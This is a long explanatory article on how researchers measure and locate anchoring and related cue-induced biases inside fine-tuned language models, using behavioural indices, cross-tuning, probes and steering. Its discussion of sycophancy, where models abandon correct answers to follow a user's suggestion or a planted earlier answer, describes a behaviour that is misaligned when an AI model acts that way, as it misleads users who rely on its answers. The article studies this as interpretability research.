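# Locating learned biases inside fine-tuned language models: anchoring and related effects

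## Anchoring, fine-tuning and what it means to locate a bias

Anchoring is a bias in which an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate towards itself. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s, and large language models show it too. In a typical test prompt from *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* by Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), the user mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114, then asks for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. If the model gives higher answers than it does to the pelican question alone, the 114 has acted as an anchor.

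Researchers can measure such a shift from the model's outputs alone, but locating its source inside the model is harder. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which developers set in stages. They first pretrain the model at length on general text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen data or rewards to turn it into an assistant. A bias could enter at either stage, and it could occupy a small part of the network or most of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field have begun to search for anchoring and related effects inside models. Their results are hard to compare without first settling what counts as such a bias and what "where" means, because different groups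 have meant different things by "where".

### Anchors and other cues

Tversky and Kahneman observed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people often make an estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. People typically adjust too little, so their estimates are biased towards the initial value, an effect Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

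This account explains anchoring as insufficient adjustment, which may or may not fit a language model. For models, it is safer to define an anchor only by its effect, as a number in the prompt that has no bearing on the right answer but still pulls the model's estimate towards itself.

Experimenters present anchors in two formats. In the irrelevant-number format, which Huang and colleagues trace to a 1996 study by Wilson and others, the number just appears beside the question, as with the slot machine. In the two-step format, the experimenter first asks whether the quantity is higher or lower than X, then asks for the quantity. The wheel of fortune used this format, and so does another of Huang and colleagues' items, where the model has to say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords before estimating the number.

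The two formats test slightly different things. A two-step anchor is presented as a candidate answer. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects could see that a wheel had picked the number by chance, but a model asked about 2,500 fjords gets no such sign and could reasonably treat the figure as a hint. The model's own "higher" or "lower" also stays in the conversation when it answers the second question. A model has no comparable reason to use the slot machine's 114. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that irrelevant numbers anchored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 29% of questions, while two-step anchors did so on 38%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 13% and 37%. However, the study set a different threshold of strength for each format, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

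Measuring anchoring requires a control prompt that lacks the anchor. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ask the model whether it intends to allocate more than 74% to some purpose and then what level it chooses; their control includes only the second question. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) keep the slot-machine sentence in the control but replace the number with a string of X characters of matching length. This is a stricter test because the gambling sentence appears in both prompts, so any remaining difference must come from the number.

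The same comparison works for irrelevant content that is not a number. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, define a cue as text that points to one answer option without giving real evidence for it. Examples are a user's remark that the answer is probably B, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, a true but irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label. When the cue is the user's own opinion, the resulting bias is usually called *sycophancy*. Cues also affect models that grade other systems' work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) measures how often a false authority cue in a judge model's standing instructions turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. An anchor is then a numerical cue, and an anchoring-type bias is any systematic shift of a model's answer towards a cue, measured against the same prompt without it. This definition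 groups biases by how one tests for them, and whether they also share a mechanism inside the model has to be determined by experiment.

### From the prompt to the answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B), and pass these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in that model). Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head at the last token can bring in information from the position of "114". The MLP block transforms the information at each position separately.

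Neither kind of part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

vector after the layer = vector before + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Unless something cancels it, whatever one layer adds to the stream stays there for all later layers, whether or not any of them uses it. This is much of the reason a bias is hard to locate.

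After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A gap of 1 between two logits makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as the other. An anchor can change the answer only by changing these scores, so in the pelican prompt, information from the position of "114" has to reach the final position, and only attention heads can move information between positions. This follows from the model's design, but experiments are needed to determine which heads are involved, at what depth, and whether fine-tuning contributed.

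A base model is a network trained to continue text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning trains it further. Instruction tuning uses example requests with good responses. Alignment tuning is a broader term for training towards the behaviour developers want, often with human preferences or automatic checks as the reward. During fine-tuning, a model usually also learns its chat format, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's.

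Fine-tuning can alter every weight, but many experimenters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes less compute. It leaves an original weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64 (the width of the thin matrices) holds about 524,000, or 3% as many. Everything that fine-tuning changed is in the adapters, and removing them restores the base model exactly. A learned bias may still not be located there, because an adapter acts only on what it receives from the rest of the network, and a small change to *W* may only activate something that pretraining had already built.

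### When a bias counts as learned in fine-tuning

A bias can reasonably be treated as learned in fine-tuning if the fine-tuned model shifts towards the cue more than its base model does on a prompt that the base model can handle equally well. Testing only the fine-tuned model therefore can't show where its anchoring came from. Huang and colleagues looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions but did not compare it with a base model, so their tracing provides evidence about how the anchor acts, but not about which stage of training is responsible.

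Published studies disagree about whether these biases come from pretraining or from later tuning. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that three human-like biases other than anchoring were stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggested that tuning was the source. Two years later, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on each other's instruction data and compared the results on 32 biases, including anchoring. Models that shared a base resembled each other more than models that shared fine-tuning data, which was evidence for pretraining as the source. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reported that four of five base models switched to the cued answer at most 4% as often as their tuned versions did, and attributed the bias largely to alignment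 tuning.

The condition that the base model can handle the prompts matters a great deal here. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta and colleagues, October), which shares three authors with the July paper, showed that most base models rarely answer correctly in chat format. A model that gives few right answers has few to abandon, so it looks resistant to cues. When given the same questions as plain text, base models often followed cues, and the apparent effect of tuning vanished or reversed in three of the four models that had shown it.

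In their next experiment, they fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. Its rate of following cues in chat format rose to at least that of a model trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning clearly caused this behaviour, but on their evidence the attention heads that carry it were already in place after pretraining. The word "learned" is therefore ambiguous, and a claim about where a learned bias sits needs to make clear whether it concerns the behaviour or the attention heads that carry it.

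Closely related biases can also differ in origin. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models at successive stages of training. Every base model already gave weight to a claim placed in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. The tendency to drop an answer because the user objects to it was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model after fine-tuning. A finding about one cue is therefore weak evidence about another, so the slot machine has to be tested separately.

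### Four senses of "where"

If fine-tuning creates or strengthens a bias, its location may mean a depth in the network, a direction in activation space, a set of components or connections, or a change in the weights.

Depth is the coarsest of these. In their July paper, Gupta and colleagues tested how well each layer's activations (the numbers in the model's vectors during a run) predict whether a cue will switch the answer. The signal peaked between 55% and 74% of the way through the network in all five model families. Huang and colleagues found that the anchor's own tokens mattered only before the middle layers. Both findings can be true, because the studies used different cues and examined different token positions. Huang and colleagues looked at the positions where the number enters, and Gupta and colleagues looked at the final position, where the answer forms. A depth is therefore hard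 to interpret without a token position. Depth also varies between models. Owusu and colleagues found the pathways for anchoring concentrated early in Llama models and in the middle to late layers of Qwen, a family from Alibaba.

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations along which some property varies. To find one for a cue, Gupta and colleagues averaged the final-position activations over prompts where the cue had switched the answer, then subtracted the average over prompts where it had not. Subtracting some of this difference from the activations during a run restored some of the lost correct answers. Such a direction is a definite list of numbers, but it doesn't belong to any single part of the network, and theirs ran through every layer.

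A claim about where a bias is located can name components, such as particular attention heads or MLP blocks, or the connections between them. The distinction matters somewhat for anchoring. When Owusu and colleagues scored both, a selection of connections reproduced the anchor's effect much more faithfully than a selection of components did. They take this as a reason to think of anchoring in terms of pathways rather than isolated "biased" parts.

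Locating a bias in the weight changes is different, because it means comparing two models to find which altered parameters make the fine-tuned model behave unlike its base. Gupta and colleagues tested this in October on the heads involved in following cues. They took the weights that govern what a head looks for and what it writes, and copied the base model's versions back into the tuned model. If tuning had put the bias into those weights, the copy should have removed it, but the tuned model still followed cues at nearly the same rate as before the copy.

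So the bias depended on a few heads in the running model, but those heads did not hold the change that fine-tuning had made, at least not in the weights that were copied. Both findings can be true because a head responds to what earlier layers put into the residual stream, so fine-tuning can change what a head does by changing its input. The July and October results also appear to conflict on whether different cues share a location. In July, the directions for a user's suggestion and for a fake earlier answer were at best loosely related, and on Llama they pointed partly opposite ways, but in October the two cues relied largely on the same few heads. These results are compatible, because one head can write different vectors on different prompts. The cues tested for shared heads did not include a numerical anchor, so it is still unknown whether the slot machine's 114 acts through the same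 heads.

### Detecting a bias and locating it

Detecting a bias inside a model means finding something in the activations that distinguishes biased runs from unbiased ones, while locating the bias means finding what produces it. Researchers usually detect a bias with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to find many kinds of information in networks, and this work started a lasting argument about what finding that information shows.

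An invented example shows how little may follow from locating a bias. A model has four layers, and its residual stream at the final position has only two coordinates. The coordinate *e* holds the estimate, and *h* is a flag for the anchor.

- Layer 1 works out an estimate for the pelican and sets *e* to 6 kg.
- In layer 2 an attention head fetches the anchor and sets *h* to +1 if it is high and −1 if it is low. Without an anchor *h* stays at 0.
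- In layer 3 an MLP block adds 2*h* to *e*.
- Layer 4 adds nothing to either coordinate, and the model outputs *e*.

The answer is 8 kg after a high anchor, 4 kg after a low one and 6 kg without any. A probe trained on *h* as it leaves layer 4 predicts with perfect accuracy whether the answer will be too high or too low, because nothing has erased the flag. But layer 4 does nothing, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show where the bias is located. After a high anchor, setting *h* to zero after layer 4 leaves the answer at 8 kg, because layer 3 has already used it. Setting *h* to zero between layers 2 and 3 brings the answer back to 6 kg.

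Real networks behave like this too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe recovered the count well from the tokens of the counted objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer, but probes found little there. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

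In language models, the gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses is usually a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down the activations behind a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of features and removed some of them. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe but not in the model's output changed 6% of its true-or-false answers. Removing features that weighed heavily in both changed 13% to 27%, depending on how many were removed, and removing random features changed 1%. The way people fit probes may be part of the problem. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that plain least-squares probes picked out directions that the network did not use, while probes with a penalty on large coefficients, tuned by intervention, largely avoided this.

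A probe alone therefore shows only a correlation. To establish that a part causes a bias, one has to intervene on it and test whether it is necessary and whether it is sufficient. A part is necessary if removing or neutralising it eliminates the bias, and sufficient if supplying it where the bias was missing produces the bias. In the toy model, the head in layer 2 is necessary. Writing +1 into *h* before layer 3 is sufficient, because it yields 8 kg with no anchor in the prompt.

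Tests of necessity can miss real causes. If the toy model had a second head that wrote the same flag, and the MLP block responded only to the flag's sign, removing either head alone would change nothing. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes. Partly for this reason, experimenters often neutralise parts in groups. Gupta and colleagues reset eight heads together to the outputs they produce when the prompt has no cue. In three of five models, this undid 69% to 92% of the switched answers, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads. In a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

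In the same paper, Gupta and colleagues tested whether a single direction was sufficient to produce the bias. They took the difference between the activations of an instruction-tuned model and those of its base model at one layer, and added it to the base model. The altered base model gave the cued wrong answer on 87% of the test items, compared with 78% for the tuned model, and a random direction had no such effect. But without a cue, the altered model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the tuned model, so the direction did more than add the bias. Even without this side effect, the result would show only one way to produce the bias in a base model, and the fine-tuned model may produce it in another.

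## Behavioural tests before and after fine-tuning

Before looking for an anchoring bias inside a model, researchers need to know how strong the bias is and whether fine-tuning changed it. Both answers depend a good deal on how the bias is measured and on the model's existing knowledge.

### Measuring the strength of an anchor

The usual measure for two-step anchors is the anchor index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman used on human subjects in 1995. The experimenter asks the same question once with a high anchor and once with a low one, then divides the gap between the median answers by the gap between the anchors:

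anchor index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the anchors were 65 and 10 and the median estimates were 45 and 25, so the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and a model that repeated them would score 1.

For their SynAnchors dataset, Huang and colleagues asked a model each of 60 two-step questions 100 times per anchor and dropped the most extreme answers. They counted a question as anchored if the answers after the high and low anchors differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4, the low end of the 0.4 to 0.6 range they give for people. Tversky and Kahneman's result would fall just below this threshold. The percentages therefore show how often a model anchors strongly, and weaker anchoring may be more common.

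The 40 irrelevant-number questions have no high and low pair, so Huang and colleagues compared answers with and without the anchor:

relative error = average of |answer with anchor − answer without| / |answer without|

If seeing 114 on the slot machine moves the model's estimate of the pelican's weight from 6 kg to 8 kg, the relative error is 0.33, above Huang and colleagues' threshold of 0.2. But random variation also raises this measure. Suppose a model ignores the anchor and answers 5 kg half the time and 10 kg the other half. A quarter of the pairs go from 5 to 10, an error of 1, a quarter go from 10 to 5, an error of 0.5, and the rest don't change. The average error is 0.375 before trimming extreme values. Huang and colleagues also require a significant difference between the paired answers, which would normally exclude this model. But a model this erratic needs only a small consistent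 shift to pass both tests.

Both of their measures also ignore the direction of the shift. They took the absolute value of the anchor index because some models' answers shifted away from the anchor on a few questions. Under the definition used here, such shifts are not anchoring, so the counts may be somewhat too high.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, avoided sampling altogether. For a question about a percentage, the method computes how likely the model is to continue the prompt with each answer from 0% to 100%, rescales these 101 probabilities to sum to 1, and takes the weighted average:

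expected value = sum of *i* × *p*(*i*) for *i* from 0 to 100

The anchoring effect is the expected value after a high anchor minus the expected value after a low one. Suppose that after a low anchor the model gives "20%" a probability of 0.6 and "40%" a probability of 0.4, for an expected value of 28. If a high anchor changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the expected value rises to 29, although the most likely answer is still 20%. The method can detect shifts too small to show up in a handful of sampled answers, and it works on base models that don't reliably answer questions. But the rescaling hides the total probability the model gave to the 101 answers.

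### How strongly models anchor

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models. The percentages are the share of questions on which each model passed their thresholds.

| Model | Two-step anchors | Irrelevant numbers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
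| Falcon3-7B | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The two lowest scores belong to the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These two models also differ from the others in size and base model, so the table can't show whether training them to reason lowered their scores. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also found less anchoring in reasoning models when language models negotiated prices. Lou and Sun (2026) found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to ignore the anchor.

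The result at the top of the table, 60.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, is less reliable. Huang and colleagues excluded questions with too few usable answers, and the model's three percentages are consistent with each other only if it had usable results on two of the 60 two-step questions. The 60.5% therefore comes almost entirely from the irrelevant-number questions, where erratic answers inflate the relative error.

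Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models on 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang presented each anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, then asked whether the quantity was higher or lower than the anchor. Jhang computed the index on logarithms because the quantities differ so much in size.

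Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, scored about 0.95. Its answers after a high anchor were typically about 2.15 times its answers after a low one, and copying the anchors exactly would give a ratio of 2.25. The model therefore followed the anchor almost completely, even though the prompt said the number was random. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 0.04, which corresponds to a difference of about 3% between the two answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small scores.

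The answer format also affected the index. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one number, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34 and gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20. A comparison before and after fine-tuning therefore has to use the same answer format, or an effect of the format may be mistaken for an effect of training.

### Knowledge and confidence

A model can have a low anchor index simply because it can already answer the question. In a trial round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many of Jhang's questions that their anchoring results did not go forward to the formal tests. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows how large this effect was for gpt-oss-120b. The model's median anchor index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where its answers were close to the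 anchor.

It is debatable whether the second result is a bias. If the quantity is invented, the anchor is the only information in the prompt about its size, so using it may be reasonable. The paper gives equal weight to this reading and to the view that the model follows anchors mechanically. It also notes that people typically fall between these extremes, relying partly on an anchor even when they know something about the answer.

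One way to address the ambiguity is to vary how credible the number is. Jhang gave models the same numbers both as the output of a random generator and as figures from a reliable source. The comparison shows whether a model is using the source, in which case it responds only to the reliable figures, or following the number itself, in which case it responds equally to both. AnchorBench, which Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues (2026) ran on fourteen models, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several pathways in the prompt.

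Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that models anchor less when they are more confident, whether or not they are right, and that post-training (the stages of training after pretraining) changes this relationship. This complicates any before-and-after test, because if fine-tuning makes a model more confident in its estimates, its anchor index may fall even if it still handles anchors the same way when unsure. To rule this out, an experimenter has to compare the two versions on questions where they are about equally confident.

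### Dividing the credit among parts of the prompt

The SynAnchors models had all been fine-tuned, but Valencia-Clavijo's results suggest that anchoring does not require fine-tuning. The six models in that study, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, had no instruction tuning, and higher anchors mostly raised their expected values. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical shift was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original human experiment. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the models answered five different questions about the United Nations and the people answered one.

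Valencia-Clavijo also asked how much the anchor contributes to the model's answer compared with the rest of the prompt. The prompts had four fields: a scene ("The spinner stopped at"), a higher-or-lower question, a direct question, and the anchor. The first three can be included or omitted in eight combinations. For each combination, the method measures how much adding the anchor changes the log-probability of a given answer. The average of the eight changes is the Banzhaf value, a measure first devised for voting power. The method repeats this calculation for all 101 answers, averages the results, and compares the high anchor with the low one.

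The anchor's measured contribution did not reliably match its effect on behaviour. In Gemma-2B, both tended to be larger with high anchors. In GPT-Neo-125M, high anchors often raised the expected value while the anchor's contribution fell. In Falcon-RW-1B, the expected value shifted by fairly large amounts, but the anchor's contributions went in both directions.

The two measures can disagree for arithmetical reasons, so a disagreement doesn't show that the anchor acts on these models indirectly. Suppose that, whichever other fields are present, a high anchor makes all 101 answers twice as likely as a low anchor does. The anchor's contribution rises, but the expected value stays the same because rescaling the probabilities cancels the common factor. Suppose instead that the high anchor raises the log-probabilities of large answers and lowers those of small answers by matching amounts. The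 expected value then rises, but the average contribution doesn't change. The average also partly reflects how the model responds to fragments, such as an anchor with no question, because seven of the eight combinations leave out part of the prompt.

Even a better-matched measure would attribute the answer only to pieces of text. Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about the internal mechanism, and a large contribution from the anchor field would be consistent with any pathway that could carry the number through the network.

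### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Instructed to Bias* found stronger biases after instruction tuning, but that comparison alone couldn't show whether the tuning data introduced the biases or brought out tendencies already in the base model. Itzhak and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment to distinguish between these possibilities.

They chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, because instruction tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. Bias scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores indicate the human-like bias. T5's score for the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes, rose from 0.09 to 0.17, while OLMo's fell from 0.00 to −0.13. For one form of belief bias, in which a conclusion's believability influences how an argument is judged, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. But the models differed in both tuning data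 and pretraining, so either could have caused the contrast.

Itzhak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each base model on the two datasets separately, a method they call cross-tuning. Flan combines more than 1,000 language tasks, and they cut it to 350,000 examples. Tulu-2 is a collection of conversations between users and assistants. They ran each of the four combinations of model and dataset with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of the LoRA adapters. This produced twelve new models.

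The researchers scored each model on 32 biases. Thirty of the tests, including the one for anchoring, came from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), with 200 scenarios per bias. A model's 32 scores form its bias profile. The researchers compared these profiles to see whether they are more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same tuning data.

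One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the other models in its group and *b* its average distance from the models in the other group. Then:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*

The silhouette score for a grouping is the average over all models. It is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap. The table gives this score for the 32-score profiles and for longer profiles of 6,000 scenario scores, followed by the average distances for the short profiles. The k-means algorithm forms two groups from the scores alone.

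| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

Grouping by base model beat grouping by tuning data on every measure. On the longer profiles, K-means clustering, run without information about how the models were trained, grouped the models by base model with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction tuning adjusts them slightly.

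The base model clearly matters more than the choice between these two datasets, but the groups overlap a lot. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, and the silhouette score was 0.104. The tuning data also had some effect, since grouping by it was significantly better than chance on the longer profiles. Much of the variation between profiles follows neither the base model nor the tuning data.

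OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models. Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing six models that other developers had made by fully fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or on a set of shared ChatGPT conversations. These models also grouped by base model. Six models is a small sample, but the replication makes it less likely that the main result depends on LoRA or on T5's unusual design.

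The seed matters to anyone studying a single bias, because some biases stayed stable across the three runs while others scored near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averaged over seeds, the scores correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. An increase in anchoring after a single fine-tuning run may therefore be due to the seed. The grouping also doesn't show what determines anchoring in particular, since anchoring is one score among 32 and could follow the tuning data even if the profile as a whole does not.

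A bias can also come from the base model without being visible there. On a second form of belief bias, OLMo scored 0.00 before fine-tuning and 0.53 after. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a latent bias, an internal tendency that fine-tuning brings out or alters. Their best evidence is that the certainty effect and the first form of belief bias mostly kept their direction when they swapped the fine-tuning datasets. Most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models positive ones, so the same dataset had different effects on different base models. This suggests that something in the base model shapes the outcome, but the latent bias is still a hypothesis because they tested only the models' outputs.

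### Identical answers from different changes

Behavioural tests can show that fine-tuning changed a bias if the base model can handle the prompts and the change exceeds the variation between seeds. Cross-tuning adds evidence about whether the bias comes from the base model or the fine-tuning data.

But neither kind of test can identify which part of the network changed. In the four-layer toy model, an attention head sets the flag *h* to +1 after a high anchor, and a later MLP block adds 2*h* to the estimate of 6 kg, giving 8 kg. Suppose fine-tuning strengthens the bias so that the answer becomes 9 kg. Training could have made the head set *h* to 1.5 instead of 1, or made the MLP block add 3*h* instead of 2*h*. Both versions answer 9 kg after a high anchor, 3 kg after a low one and 6 kg without an anchor. They would have the same anchor index, relative error and expected values, and more prompts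 of these kinds would not distinguish them. Measuring *h* after layer 2 would, because after a high anchor it is 1.5 in the first version and 1 in the second.

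## Probes and steering: biases as directions in activations

Measuring *h* is easy in the toy model because its residual stream has only two coordinates, both with known meanings. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates at every position, and nobody has labelled them. If a flag like *h* exists there, it is probably spread over many coordinates, so researchers first have to find the combination that represents it. They usually do this by subtracting one average activation from another, as Gupta and colleagues did in July.

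### One direction, two uses

Suppose a model with two-coordinate activations answers multiple-choice questions, each with a cue that points to a wrong option. In three runs the model follows the cue, and its activations are (4, 5), (6, 5) and (5, 8), which average (5, 6). In three others it keeps the right answer, with activations (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 3), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives a direction *d* of length 1:

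*d* = (average when the cue won − average when it lost) / length of the difference = (0.6, 0.8)

To use *d* as a probe, one multiplies a new activation by it, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results:

score = 0.6 × first coordinate + 0.8 × second coordinate

Of four new runs, the cue wins in (4, 1) and (5, 4), which score 3.2 and 6.2, and loses in (3, 3) and (1, 2), which score 4.2 and 2.2. Pairing each win with each loss gives four pairs, and the win has the higher score in three of them. This fraction, 0.75, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe gives 1.

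The same direction can also be used to steer the model. Suppose the later layers compute the gap between the cued option's logit and the right option's as the first coordinate minus 3.5, so the model picks the cued option whenever the gap is positive. Subtracting 2*d*, which is (1.2, 1.6), moves (4, 1) to (2.8, −0.6). The gap falls from 0.5 to −0.7, and the model gives the right answer. The other run moves from (5, 4) to (3.8, 2.4), where the gap is still 0.3, so the model still picks the cued option.

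These later layers never use the second coordinate. It entered *d* only because it happened to differ between the two groups in the first six runs, and on the new runs it made the probe worse. Steering along *d* mostly changes this coordinate, which doesn't affect the answer. In a real network, other computations may depend on such a coordinate, and steering would then disturb them.

More generally, if the later layers weight the coordinates by a vector *w*, subtracting α*d* changes the gap by

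change in gap = −α × (*w* · *d*)

where *w* · *d* is the same multiply-and-add operation as the probe score. Real layers are not linear, so this holds only roughly, but it shows why the two uses can come apart. A probe works if *d* separates the two groups. Steering works if *d* overlaps with what the later layers use.

Experimenters usually compare steering with a push of equal size in a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has an overlap of only about 1/64 with any given unit vector *w*. If the random push does nothing and the steering direction *d* changes the answer, the effect isn't just damage from disturbing the network. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because any direction that overlaps reasonably with the output would pass it, even one unrelated to the bias.

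The logit gap between two answers is also the logarithm of the odds between them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) bases its model of steering on an argument about log odds, though it notes that why steering works remains unclear. If steering subtracts a fixed amount from the log odds, its effect on the answers' probabilities depends on how close they were to begin with. Subtracting 1 lowers a probability of 50% to 27%, but one of 99% only to 97%. A direction could therefore contribute causally to every biased answer even if steering against it reversed only those where the two probabilities were close.

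### Seven cues in five model families

In their July study, Gupta and colleagues built such directions for seven cues in tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. Four of the cues are the user's suggestion, the fake earlier answer, the irrelevant fact and the mislabelled worked examples. The other three are an irrelevant argument for a wrong option and two sets of worked examples with a misleading pattern, such as questions that end in the word "squares" whenever a certain letter is the answer. None of the cues is a number, so the study covers biases similar to anchoring but does not test numerical anchoring itself.

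Each question came in two versions, with and without the cue, and the model had to answer with a single letter. The researchers sorted the pairs by what the model did:

- A pair is *flipped* if the model was right without the cue and chose the cued wrong letter with it.
- A pair is *resisted* if the model was right both times.

They dropped pairs where the model was wrong without the cue or where the cue pointed to the right answer. Both groups therefore contain the cue, and in both the model could answer the question without it. This is a strength of the design, because a probe can't succeed just by detecting a cue.

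The cues differed a lot in strength. Among flipped and resisted pairs, a user's suggestion flipped 34% on Llama and a fake earlier answer flipped 73%. The fake earlier answer flipped OLMo's answer about 99% of the time, which left too few resisted pairs to compute a direction.

For each cue, the researchers computed *d* on three of the four question sets and tested it on the fourth, using the final-position activations from all layers at once. This guards against a direction that only picks up the subject matter of one set. In all 116 tests, *d* beat random directions. The table shows the averages and the steering results.

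| Tuned model | Held-out AUROC | Flipped answers corrected by steering | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.82 | 20.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 14.6% | 97.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.76 | 15.7% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 7.4% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 13.2% | 90.4% |

The signal was strongest between 55% and 74% of the way through each network. On Llama, the best single layer (17 of 32) reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for all layers together, so the early layers mostly added noise.

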